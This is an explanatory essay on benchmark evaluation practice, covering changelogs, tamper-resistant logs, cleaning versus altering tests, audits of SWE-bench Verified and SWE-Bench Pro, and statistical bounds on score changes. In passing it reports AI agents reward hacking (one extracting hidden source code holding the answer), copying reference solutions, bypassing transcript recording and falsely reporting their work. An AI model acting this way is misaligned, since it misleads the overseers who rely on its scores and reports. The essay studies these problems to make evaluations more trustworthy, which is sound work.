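A changed benchmark needs a new version number so that readers can tell that two scores are not comparable without reading a log. Inspect Evals, a collection of more than 200 tasks for Inspect, gives each task a number and a letter, as its *Task Versioning* describes. The number goes up when new results may not be comparable with old ones, and the letter advances when the way to call the task changes. A task that goes from 1-C to 2-C may therefore produce different scores even though the command is the same.

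Inspect Evals' *Versioning and Changelog Policy* gives a format for changelog entries that includes the benchmark's name, its new version and a description of the change. According to Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time*, people who ignore versions may credit the model with an improvement that came from a change to the test.

Epoch AI publishes a changelog of this kind for its own runs of SWE-bench Verified:

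| Version | Date | Change | Stated effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0.0 | 12 February 2026 | Major upgrade of the harness, environments and token limits | Performance improved "significantly"; key models re-evaluated |
| 2.0.1 | 13 February 2026 | Newer version of Inspect | None expected |
| 2.0.2 | 13 February 2026 | Claude Code and Codex added as harnesses, new OpenAI tools, and a fix for counting Google models' reasoning tokens | None expected, because the changes did not apply to models already evaluated |
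| 2.0.3 | 6 March 2026 | Tidier logic for giving tools to newer OpenAI models | None expected |

The column for effects makes this more useful than an ordinary software changelog. Epoch AI also reran key models after the major upgrade, and its default graph leaves out everything before version 2.0.0, so readers don't accidentally compare results from before and after it. The entry for 2.0.0 is weaker because it combines three changes without giving a figure for the effect of any of them, so a reader can't tell how much of the improvement came from the larger token limits. The later entries give expected effects rather than measured ones, which seems reasonable for a routine upgrade.

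The Every Eval Ever project is trying to put results from many organisations into one format. Each record is a structured text file that must contain the source of the result, the evaluation software, the model, the scores, an identifier for the run and the record's creation date. It also has a field for the relationship between evaluator and developer. A second, optional file holds the answers to individual items, and the main record can include that file's hash. If the source doesn't give a setting such as temperature, the record marks it as missing instead of filling in a likely default.

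Accepted records can't be changed, so contributors fix mistakes through separate corrections or retractions. Conflicting results can stay side by side. For example, evaluators have reported both 63.7 and 48.8 for the model LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, because they used different harnesses (the software that runs the test).

A shared format can't supply facts that the original evaluators left out. By May 2026 the collection had more than 200,000 results, most of them from papers. Batzner and colleagues found that, on average across 31 source formats, temperature was recorded in 23% of cases and the service that ran the model in 27%. The format also makes the date of the run optional and has no main field for changes made during a run. Evaluators would have to put those changes under additional details, where other people's software may not read them.

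### Where records fail

**Hosted models can change silently.** A provider can point a name such as "gpt-4o" to a new model without telling anyone, so two runs with identical configurations may have tested different models. For this reason, Moghadasi and Ghaderi ask for the date of every run. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) presents TRACE, a tool that records both the model name the researcher requested and the one the provider returned. The returned name is often more specific. One conversion by Batzner and colleagues turned "gpt-4o-mini" into "gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18".

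Even a dated model name is reliable only if the provider is honest, and it may not reflect changes in the software that runs the model. An evaluator can run the same set of items at the start and end of a long evaluation to check for changes. This would catch a large change, but a small one would be indistinguishable from the ordinary variation between reruns.

When Inspect runs a set of evaluations together, it retries failed ones up to ten times by default. Once a retry succeeds, Inspect deletes the logs of the failed attempts unless the evaluator sets `--no-retry-cleanup`, an option described in UK AISI's *Eval Sets*. This default keeps folders tidy, and most of the deleted failures are probably network errors. But if certain answers from the model crash the scorer, the retries give the model extra attempts at those items, and the deleted logs were the best evidence of that.

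People can also delete completed runs with disappointing scores, and no default setting will prevent this. A register of runs would reveal the deletions if the team enters each run before anyone knows its result. Inspect can print a line with the run's identifier before the first item starts. If the team's software sends that line to a server that the team can't edit, the team will have to explain any run without a surviving log.

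**Logs written afterwards** are less reliable, because the author already knows the results and may give a reason that only occurred to them later. The engineer in the example might honestly remember that the machine was slow and forget that the pass rate was on the screen. Teams should write the entry before they resume the run. An entry reconstructed from memory is still better than none, as long as it is labelled as a reconstruction and gives the date it was written.

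The most serious weakness is that the party under test can often edit the logs. Inspect's function for changing an individual score keeps the original value, records the editor's name and reason, and adds the edit to the item's history. This protects against carelessness but not dishonesty, because Inspect can also load a log, alter any part of it and write it back. The editor's name is also only a text field, so the person making the change can enter any name.

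A developer that evaluates its own model can make its logs more credible by sending a hash of each one to an outside party as soon as the run ends, which would expose any later edit. The hash would not reveal edits made before the run ended or errors in what the harness recorded. Inspect had a recording bug until October 2026. When an agent edited an earlier message, the inputs and outputs already in the log could change too.

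An AI agent under test may also be able to interfere with its own record. Another Inspect release that month fixed a flaw that let an agent's commands bypass transcript recording. TRACE reduces this risk by hiding its logging software from the agent. Writing the log from outside the agent's container, under an account the agent can't use, is safer still. The same precaution makes sense when an agent runs the evaluation for a human team, since agents sometimes report their work falsely.

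## Telling justified data cleaning from altering the test

Suppose a deviation log records, accurately and on time, that an engineer dropped 60 items because their tests were broken. Readers still can't tell whether the engineer cleaned up the benchmark or made it easier for one model. The entry could read the same in both cases, and the engineer may believe that every removal was fair.

Five tests help to separate cleaning from alteration:

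1. Someone can demonstrate the fault without knowing the model's score.
2. Whoever decided on the change was outcome-blind, or the report states that they were not.
3. The evaluator applied the same rule to passed and failed items, and to every model in the comparison.
4. The benchmark still measures the same thing.
5. A reader can recover the original score.

### The case for each test

A model's failure on an item is a reason to check the item, but evidence that the item is faulty has to come from somewhere else, because the item is there to find out whether models fail it. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) audited nine benchmarks in which models apply written rules to individual cases. One of them includes a tax form with the instruction to enter zero if a subtraction gives a negative number. The program that produced the answer key did not apply this instruction,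 and on one item it turned a tax bill of $703 into a refund of $387. Anyone with the form and a calculator can confirm the mistake, which affected 27 of the 300 answers.

The 16 SWE-bench Verified items that Epoch AI leaves out also meet this standard. According to Epoch AI, typical problems are conflicting package versions and tests that need network access. These faults come from how the items interact with Epoch AI's infrastructure, since models had solved 11 of the 16 at least once in the public "Bash Only" comparison.

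A demonstrable fault isn't enough to justify removing a task, because a determined reader can find something wrong with almost any task taken from real software. Deciding which faults are serious takes judgement, and people who know that a removal would help their model will tend to judge borderline tasks harshly. This is why it's better to decide on removals without knowing the results, but that is often impossible because engineers discover many faults by reading failed runs. A team that had seen the results should say so and show how much the score depends on its judgement.

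Anthropic reported in its 2026 system card (a developer's report on a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview that it suspected its models had memorised solutions to some SWE-bench items. It had another model estimate the probability of memorisation for each patch. Because Anthropic already had the scores, any single cut-off for removing items would have looked suspicious, so it published the pass rates across the whole range of cut-offs. At its reference cut-off, which removed 8% to 15% of the items in each of three benchmarks, Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 percentage points.

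In the same analysis, Anthropic treated the models equally by removing an item for all of them if any attempt by any model looked memorised, which kept the denominator the same. Treating passed and failed items equally is just as important, as the arithmetic below shows.

A change to a test can fix real faults but also replace its construct, the researchers' term for what the test is meant to measure. Mythos Preview scored 82% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, under the published time limits. Anthropic argued that these limits can penalise a model for generating text slowly. It reran the benchmark with the maintainers' latest fixes and a four-hour limit, about four times the original, and the score rose to 92.1%. Whether the longer limit counts as data cleaning depends on whether the benchmark was meant to measure speed.

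Anthropic published both figures and tested GPT-5.4 under the new conditions, where its score rose from 68.3% to 75.3%. But it changed the tasks and the time limit together, so these scores don't show how much of the increase came from repairing faults, and the 92.1% is best read as an honestly reported score on a different test.

Any of these judgements can be wrong, so readers have to be able to recover the original score. A reader who disagrees with the cleaning needs either the uncleaned score or a list of the affected items with their results.

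Disclosure can fully satisfy two of the five tests. An evaluator who wasn't outcome-blind can say so, and one who publishes the original score makes it recoverable. Disclosure can't supply evidence of a fault where none exists. It can't make one-sided cleaning fair either, although publishing the results for each item would let someone else redo the cleaning properly. If the construct has changed, the evaluator should rename the benchmark as well as disclose the change.

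### One-sided cleaning of a 500-item benchmark

Suppose a model passes 300 of 500 items, and a full review finds faults in 60 of the items it failed and 40 of those it passed. The model's score then depends on which faulty items the evaluator drops.

| Treatment | Passes / items | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every item | 300 / 500 | 60.0% |
| Drop only the 60 faulty failures | 300 / 440 | 68.2% |
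| Drop all 100 faulty items | 260 / 400 | 65.0% |
| Drop only the 40 faulty passes | 260 / 460 | 56.5% |

An engineer who reviews only the failures and drops the faulty items raises the score from 60.0% to 68.2%. Every dropped item really was faulty, but when the evaluator also drops the faulty items among the passes, the score falls to 65.0%. The other 3.2 points of the gain came from reviewing only the failures.

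The 5.0 points arise because faults were more common among the failures (30%) than among the passes (13%). Suppose instead that the faults were harmless, so that 60 of the 100 faulty items were passes and 40 were failures, in line with the overall pass rate. Dropping all of them leaves the score at 240 out of 400, or 60.0%. Dropping only the faulty failures gives 300 out of 460, or 65.2%. The score rises even though the faults had no effect on the model, because removing a failure reduces the total but not the number of passes.

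Faulty passes are easy to overlook because engineers rarely have a reason to investigate a success. Xiao and Cai found one in an office-work benchmark where an agent has to tell managers the total cost of some equipment and whether the budget covers it. When they gave the scorer replies with the correct totals but the wrong answer about the budget, it awarded full credit.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, reports a real counterpart to the 500-item example. ImageNet-Hard consists of images that an earlier model had misclassified, and Guo had a fresh set of human labels for about half of them. Guo first accepted the new labels in addition to the old ones, which can turn failures into passes but not the reverse. The best model's score rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. Guo then accepted only the new labels and kept only the images where the human labellers had found an object from ImageNet's list.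 This also removed undeserved passes, and the score rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

The same problem occurs in other fields. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) examines studies in which a language model labels job data and researchers check only the records the model flags. In its LinkedIn data, all of the bias came from records the model had wrongly left unflagged, so checking the flagged ones would not have revealed it.

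An evaluator who doesn't have time to review everything can review all the failures and a random sample of the passes. If 10 of 75 sampled passes are faulty, about 40 of all 300 passes probably are. The sample is enough to estimate how much correcting only the failures would skew the score, but not to correct each item.

### Dropping items or repairing them

Dropping all 100 faulty items gives the same result as assuming that the model would have passed 65% of them, its rate on the sound items. Repairing them replaces that assumption with a measurement. Suppose the evaluator fixes the scorer and regrades the saved answers to the faulty items. Of the 60 answers originally marked wrong, 45 turn out to be correct, and of the 40 marked correct, 10 turn out to be wrong. The score becomes (300 + 45 − 10) / 500, or 67.0%. It could have been anywhere from 52.0% to 72.0%, depending on how many of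 the 100 answers were correct. The evaluator has to regrade the passes as well as the failures, because regrading only the failures would have given 69.0%.

Repairing faulty items is usually better than removing them, when possible, because it preserves the number of items and the mix of easy and hard ones. Xiao and Cai distinguish faults that an evaluator can fix by regrading saved answers from those that require new runs because the question must change.

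They also repaired the scorer of another tax benchmark. It deleted decimal points, so it read $259,487.13 as 25,948,713, and it couldn't give credit on items where the right answer was zero. Fixing both faults raised three models' scores from 8 or 9 out of 96 to between 87 and 91, with no change to their answers. The benchmark also has an item that leaves out the tax rates needed to solve it. Adding them would produce a new item, and every model would have to attempt it again.

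The two kinds of change are easily mixed. Anthropic's version of GraphWalks, a test of searching through large networks, fixes the scoring of empty answers and rewords the prompt. An evaluator could apply the scoring fix to old answers, but the new wording requires fresh runs. Regrading an agent's work is also limited if the agent could see the faulty scorer's feedback while it worked, because it might have acted differently under the repaired scorer.

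A fair correction will sometimes turn passes into failures. When Xiao and Cai corrected the tax form's answer key, the three models together gained 61 passes and lost one, because one model had made errors that happened to cancel out and match the faulty key. The lost pass is mildly reassuring because it shows that the correction could remove passes as well as add them.

Repairs can also introduce new faults. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes a pipeline that could read only 44% of a model's answers to TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and marked the rest wrong. The repaired version always listed the correct options first, so any slight preference for early options inflated the score, which reached 100% in one run. The auditors noticed the fault only when they inspected the model's probabilities for individual answers. After any repair, an evaluator should at least run the scorer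 on known correct answers and a few known wrong ones.

Dropping an item is still necessary if nobody can establish the right answer or if new runs would cost too much. Xiao and Cai require anyone who excludes items to report the original and remaining item counts, because the exclusion changes what the score covers.

The items left after cleaning may also be of a different kind from the originals. Guo took 5,735 images that most classifiers got wrong and kept the 444 that two independent groups of labellers agreed contained only the labelled type of object. Accuracy was 44% on these images and 22% on the full set. Some of this increase came from removing wrong labels, but the stricter selection also removed images with several kinds of object, which may be harder to classify.

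### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI's first audit examined whether the remaining failures came from limitations in the models or flaws in the benchmark. OpenAI selected the 138 items that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each item, and another team checked every problem they reported.

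They found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the 138 items, or 82 items:

- **Narrow tests (35.5%, or 49 items)** demand a particular implementation and reject other correct ones. One item from the code checker pylint asks for support for Python's type hints. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails.
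- **Wide tests (18.8%, or 26 items)** check for things that the description doesn't request. An item from the mathematics library SymPy comes from a code change that fixed three problems. The description covers one of them, while the tests cover all three.
- **Other flaws (5.1%, or 7 items)** didn't fit either category.

The 59.4% is a share of the items that o3 often failed, not of the whole benchmark. If the reviewers were right about all 82, at least 16.4% of the 500 items have serious flaws, well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5% to 10%. The true share could be higher, because the audit did not cover the other 362 items.

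An audit that samples from failures is also likely to find items whose tests reject correct solutions, because models keep failing them, and to miss items whose tests accept bad solutions, because models keep passing them. The audit is therefore good evidence that SWE-bench Verified contained many unfair failures, but almost no evidence about unfair passes. Anyone who used it to correct a score would be in the same position as the engineer who got 68.2%.

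Checking the items that models get wrong is an efficient way to find faults, but it gives a poor estimate of how common they are. In Guo's work on ImageNet, about 11% of all labels were wrong, compared with 28% among images that a single classifier missed and 61% among those that all 66 classifiers missed.

Later scores show that most of the 82 flawed items were not impossible, at least for Mythos Preview. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. Mythos Preview averaged 93.9% on all 500 items, or about 470 passes per trial. Even if it passed all 418 other items, it must also have passed more than 51 of the 82 on average. OpenAI's wording allowed for this, since it called the flawed items "extremely difficult or impossible".

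Some of these passes may have come from memory. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that the company had judged almost impossible. On one, from the web framework Django, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description didn't ask for. The model's reasoning included the detail that this parameter had been added around version 4.1, which it had apparently learned from the release notes during training. Other passes may be legitimate, because a model can sometimes guess an unstated requirement from the surrounding code, and the reviewers may have been too harsh on some items. Anthropic concluded that memorisation doesn't explain Mythos Preview's improvement, although it found signs that the model had memorised some of the harder items.

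An evaluator can't treat the 82 flawed items as guaranteed failures and raise the score to compensate. A pass on one of them is also hard to interpret. The sound way to produce a cleaned score is to drop all 82 for every model, including any it passed, and to note that nobody has reviewed the rest. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

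That recommendation didn't last. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI audited the benchmark in a similar way. It used an automated filter to check the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, which flagged 286 potentially broken tasks. Those tasks then went through two separate reviews.

In one review, AI agents investigated each task several times with access to its code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review flagged 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five experienced software engineers reviewed each task and identified 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

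This audit could detect faults that made tasks too easy to pass as well as faults that made them too hard. Besides overly strict tests, vague prompts and misleading prompts, it had a category for tests that check too little and let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers chose this category as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), and the pipeline chose it for 4.1% (about 30). No other category showed a larger disagreement between the two reviews. Lenient tests may be harder to spot because the reviewer has to imagine a wrong solution that would pass.

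The engineers' procedure was also closer to outcome-blind. They had to judge each task from its description, tests and reference solution before they looked at the pipeline's analysis or any model's attempt. But a filter had selected the tasks partly based on those attempts, and if the engineers knew that, they may have expected to find faults.

The main gap is that neither the engineers nor the investigating agents reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter didn't select, yet both percentages count all of them as sound. Reviewing a random sample of those tasks would have tested that assumption. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), which uses the pattern of many models' answers to find suspicious labels, found that 81% of flagged items were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of unflagged ones. The filter for SWE-Bench Pro may have been just as accurate, but OpenAI's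 published results don't establish that.

As with SWE-bench Verified, the best score shows that at least some of the broken tasks could be passed. The engineers' list contains 69 tasks with lenient tests and about 180 others. A model that failed all of the others could score at most about 75%, but the best score was 80.3%.

Copying is one likely explanation, since Dan and colleagues caught a model taking reference solutions from GitHub. The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already removed SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. It replaced the benchmark for every model at once, and the ranking still changed. Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8. A change that shifts the ranking can be fair, but it needs a justification that doesn't depend on the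 new ranking.

### Removing successes: METR's GPT-5.4 estimate

Evaluators also clean results by taking away successes, usually because of reward hacking, in which a model gets credit from the scorer without doing what the test is meant to measure.

METR expresses a model's ability as a time horizon. It estimates how long each of more than a hundred software tasks takes a human expert, then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4's results at first implied a time horizon of roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes were reward hacks, and once METR discounted them, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

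According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the model being tested attempts each task six times. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff flag others by hand, and several people review the flagged runs before deciding whether to change their grades.

Discounting the hacks seems to be justified cleaning, even though it more than halved the result. Reviewers can see in the trajectory how the model obtained its answer. Discounting the hacks also brings the test closer to what a time horizon is supposed to measure, which is the ability to do the work. Readers also have both estimates.

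However, the reviewers aren't blind to outcomes, because disqualifying a run only matters if it appeared to succeed. Disqualification can only lower the result, so unfair failures need to be corrected too. METR does this at least partly by checking whether the model had enough tokens to finish and restarting runs after infrastructure faults.

Deciding what to do with a disqualified run is harder. METR's standard method is to count it as a failure, which assumes that the model would not have solved the task honestly. Sometimes the model could have done so but found the shortcut first. Discarding the run avoids that assumption but removes information.

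The difference was very large when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model tested on METR's standard harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
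| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | not given |

Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval became so wide. METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Publishing all three was still useful because readers can see that the estimate depends mainly on how cheating is treated. OpenAI's playbook asks evaluators to explain which successes they disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on that judgement.

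### Ambiguous items, disputed keys and refusals

Some items have no demonstrable right answer. In PolicyGuardBench, one of the benchmarks in Xiao and Cai's audit, models judge whether an agent's actions broke a policy. The test set contains 60 groups of items with identical text but conflicting answers. A model that gives the same answer to the same text must disagree with the answer key at least 61 times, however capable it is. These conflicts prove that something is wrong, but they don't show which answers to keep.

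An evaluator can drop ambiguous items for every model, or accept both answers if both readings are reasonable. Clarifying the question is also legitimate, but it may create a different task. For example, one benchmark on airline baggage rules doesn't specify how to allocate bags when several arrangements are allowed. Adding an instruction to choose the cheapest arrangement removes the ambiguity, but the item then tests whether a model can minimise cost.

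Not every vague prompt is faulty, though. Software engineers routinely work out unstated requirements from the surrounding code, and a coding benchmark may be meant to test that skill. OpenAI therefore gave its investigating agents access to each project so they could separate ambiguity a competent programmer would resolve from requirements nobody could have inferred.

The number of errors found in a disputed answer key depends on who judges the labels. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) examined a dataset in which people had chosen the better of two AI responses. One AI judge confirmed 191 errors in the test labels, at least two of three judges confirmed 118, and all three confirmed 38. The judges differed mainly in how much evidence they required before calling a label wrong. The evaluation plan should therefore specify the standard for calling a label wrong. If it didn't, the evaluator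 should report the score under each standard.

Leaving some disputes open can also help. *HLE-Verified* (2026) reviewed the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions. It verified 668 without changes, revised and then verified 1,143, and placed 689 in a separate set marked as uncertain. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the new version. *HLE-Verified* published the uncertain set with its documentation, so specialists can settle those questions later and nobody has to classify them as sound or broken before then.

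Items that one model declines to answer are difficult for a different reason, since there may be nothing wrong with them. ConditionalQA, a benchmark of questions about policy documents, has an official scorer that ignores any question without a submitted answer. Xiao and Cai ran three models on 285 questions and asked for answers in a fixed format. Haiku 5.5 submitted all 285, while Gemma 4 31B produced no valid submission for 53. The two models received almost the same official score, 58.6% and 58.0%. When Xiao and Cai counted missing answers as zero, Gemma's score fell to 47.2%. Gemma's missing answers were formatting failures rather than refusals, but skipping refusals would have the same effect.

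Even when refused items are removed for every model rather than just the one that refused them, that model's refusals still determine which items are scored. Suppose model A refuses 50 of 500 items and passes 300 of the others, while model B answers everything and passes 310, including 20 of the 50 that A refused. B leads by 62.0% to 60.0% on all 500 items, but A leads by 66.7% to 64.4% on the 450 that A answered.

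The right comparison depends on the claim. Someone choosing a model for everyday work cares about the 500, because a refusal leaves the work undone. Someone assessing whether a model could help with a cyberattack may care more about what it can do when it doesn't refuse. In that case, counting refusals as failures could make a dangerous model look harmless. For an ordinary benchmark score, the evaluator should count refusals as failures and report how many there were. To support a claim about underlying ability, the evaluator needs separate runs in which the model doesn't refuse, because dropping the refused items leaves its ability on them unknown.

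## Measuring how far a change moved the score

When an evaluator excludes items without running the model on them, they can't know the full score, but they can calculate its lowest and highest possible values. Suppose a benchmark has N items, the evaluator excludes k of them, and the model passes a share s of the rest. The model has passed s(N − k) items. If it would have failed every excluded item, its full score is s(N − k)/N. If it would have passed them all, its full score is (s(N − k) + k)/N. These limits are k/N apart, whatever the model scored.

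A model that passes 388 of 484 items scores 80.2%. On all 500 items it would score between 77.6% (388/500), if it failed all 16 missing items, and 80.8% (404/500), if it passed them all. The reported score could therefore be up to 2.6 points too high but only 0.6 points too low. The better the model, the more lopsided this range gets, because the missing items could lower a high score much more than they could raise it.

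Epoch AI excluded 16 of the 500 items in SWE-bench Verified and calculated the most this could change a score. A model that passed all 484 remaining items but would have failed the other 16 scores 100% instead of 96.8%, a difference of 3.2 points. Epoch AI expects the real effect to be far smaller. In the public "Bash Only" comparison, GPT-5 Mini scored 59.9% on all 500 items and 59.8% without the 16, which implies that it passed about ten of them, almost the same rate as on the rest. Epoch AI also notes that models solved 11 of the 16 at least once in that comparison. It amended the test list of one other item, which can change the score by at most another 0.2 points.

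This is good evidence for a model of moderate ability but weaker evidence for a strong one. If a model scores 95% on the 484 items and can pass only those 11 of the other 16, its score on all 500 is 94.2%, which is 0.8 points lower.

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ran GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 items and Anthropic ran Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489, although Anthropic later fixed the missing items and ran all 500. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* says that OpenAI also used 477 for its o3 and o4-mini models because of infrastructure problems. The table shows what a score of 75% on each subset would imply.

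| Items run | Items missing | Width of the range | Full score, if the model passed 75% of the items run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 477 | 23 | 4.6 points | 71.6% to 76.2% |
| 484 | 16 | 3.2 points | 72.6% to 75.8% |
| 489 | 11 | 2.2 points | 73.4% to 75.6% |

Two models that score 75% on different subsets could therefore be a few points apart on the full benchmark, with either one ahead. The 477-item and 489-item subsets must share at least 466 items, so a reader with item-level results for both models could compare them on the shared items.

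Bounds stop being useful when an evaluator excludes many tasks. If an evaluator dropped the roughly 30% of SWE-Bench Pro that OpenAI considers broken, the range would be about 30 points wide.

They also work only for a plain pass rate. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its estimated 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only improve its results. Without a few failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve became steeper and crossed the 50% line at a shorter task length. For a metric like this, an evaluator has to redo the whole calculation without the excluded items. METR did this, excluding the roughly 15% of its tasks that are public. Most models' time horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59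 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because of its high scores on a handful of research tasks.

### Running the same items under both settings

A new prompt or time limit can affect every item, so a bound on the score change would usually be too wide to help. The evaluator can instead measure the change directly with a paired comparison, running the same model on the same items under the old and new settings and comparing the results item by item.

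Here is an example with 500 items:

| | Passes under new settings | Fails under new settings |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes under old settings** | 280 | 20 |
| **Fails under old settings** | 32 | 168 |

The score rises from 300 passes to 312, or by 2.4 points. Only the 52 items with different results contribute to that difference. If b items changed from fail to pass and c changed from pass to fail, the difference is (b − c)/N. Its standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

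√(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N

With b = 32 and c = 20, the standard error is 1.4 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from −0.4 to 5.2 points, so the new settings may have had no effect. An evaluator who treated the two runs as unrelated samples would get a standard error of 3.1 points, because that calculation counts differences in item difficulty as noise even though both runs used the same items.

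With several runs under each setting, the evaluator can subtract each item's pass rate under one setting from its pass rate under the other. The standard error of the mean difference is then the standard deviation of the N per-item differences divided by √N.

Some of the 52 items would probably have changed anyway. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran twelve set-ups on SWE-bench Verified ten times each, changing nothing between runs. In one set-up, the model DeepSWE-preview passed 34.4% of the items on average. They estimated that in five attempts it would pass 52.9% of the items at least once but only 15.5% every time, so it would pass about 37% of the items on some attempts and fail them on others.

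Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model's output repeatable, did not remove this variation. Rounding and the way a server groups requests can still affect which word the model chooses. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens and then differed in a trivial phrase. After that, one run searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the item.

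The median standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at that level, an evaluator needs nine runs under each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference of 1 point takes 36 runs, and 5 points takes two. By the same formula, half a point would take about 140 runs, which few teams could justify. For a change that small, a bound calculated from the logs may be the only practical estimate.

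A result for one model may not apply to another. On the same harness, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to zero cut DeepSWE-preview's average score from 31.4% to 20.4%. Lowering it from 0.2 to zero made no detectable difference to Devstral-2, which scored 63.5% and 63.8%.

### Memory limits and crashes

Evaluators may not count a bigger machine as a change to the test. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system killed a container as soon as it exceeded that amount, whereas the leaderboard's provider allowed brief overruns.

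Anthropic then ran the benchmark with six different resource allowances, keeping the Claude model, harness and tasks the same.

| Allowance | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | No clear change (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the allowance had no real effect. Up to three times the recommended amount, the extra resources mostly prevented crashes. Beyond that, the score rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, because agents could use methods that the limit had ruled out. On a statistics task, for example, some models begin by installing many standard Python libraries. Under a tight limit, they run out of memory before writing any of the solution,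 but a model that programs the mathematics from scratch can still finish. The memory limit therefore affects which approaches score well.

Scores did not clearly improve at three times the recommended amount, and Anthropic found that most of the attempts that crashed under the strict limit would have failed anyway. Dropping crashed attempts from the denominator can therefore overstate a model's score. For example, if a model passed 60% of all its attempts under the strict limit and 5.8% crashed, dropping the crashes would raise its score to 63.7%, whereas preventing most of them would hardly have changed it.

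The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory. Anthropic made ten attempts at each of 227 items and found that five times the baseline memory raised the score by 1.54 points. It advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the configurations are documented and matched. That seems a reasonable rule of thumb, but most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own models. Several of them showed an effect in the same direction, though its size varied, and Anthropic has not tested other developers' models rigorously. It also noticed that scores seemed to vary with the time of day, perhaps because the service running the model was busier at some hours, but did not measure this.

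Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both the resources a container is guaranteed and the resource level at which the system kills it. The gap between the two should be wide enough to prevent accidental crashes but not wide enough to change the score. The Terminal-Bench team has since used this method to set the resources for version 4.0 of the benchmark. That version also gives agents eight hours for every task, so frontier models now rarely or never run out of time.

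### Trying several settings and reporting the best

Choosing the best of several settings inflates a score, just as reporting only the best of several runs does. Suppose an engineer tries five equally good prompts and runs the benchmark once with each. If the variation between runs follows a normal distribution, the best of the five runs is expected to be 1.16 standard deviations above the average. Bjarnason and colleagues found a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so the reported score would be about 1.7 points too high.

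| Equivalent settings tried | Expected inflation of the best score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 points |
| 3 | 1.3 points |
| 5 | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 2.3 points |
| 20 | 2.8 points |

Assuming a normal distribution seems safe enough. Eleven of the twelve set-ups passed a normality test, although ten runs are too few to reveal a modest departure.

The log of the winning run would look normal, so a reader can detect this inflation only if the evaluator reports how many settings they tried. The evaluator can't correct the score just by subtracting 1.7 points, because part of the winner's lead may come from a better prompt. The simplest remedy is to run the winning setting again and report only the new score, since the luck that helped it win won't carry over. The new score may still be somewhat high if the engineer tuned the prompt to these particular items. METR deals with this by choosing the harness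 for each model on a small development set of tasks and then scoring the model on a larger, separate set.

Leech, Vazquez and colleagues (2024), in *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning*, catalogued this and many similar ways to inflate a result. Their list has 44 entries, and several of them are deviations of the kind an evaluator might record in a log:

- **Prompt, harness and runtime hacking** mean choosing the prompt, the evaluation software or settings such as temperature after seeing which gives the best score.
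- **Subset hacking** means cutting down the benchmark until one's own model wins.
- **Golden seed** means training or tuning a model with many random starting values and keeping the best result. In one example, the best of 10,000 starting values gave a spurious gain of 1.82% on ImageNet.
- **Point scores** are single-run results with no indication of their uncertainty.

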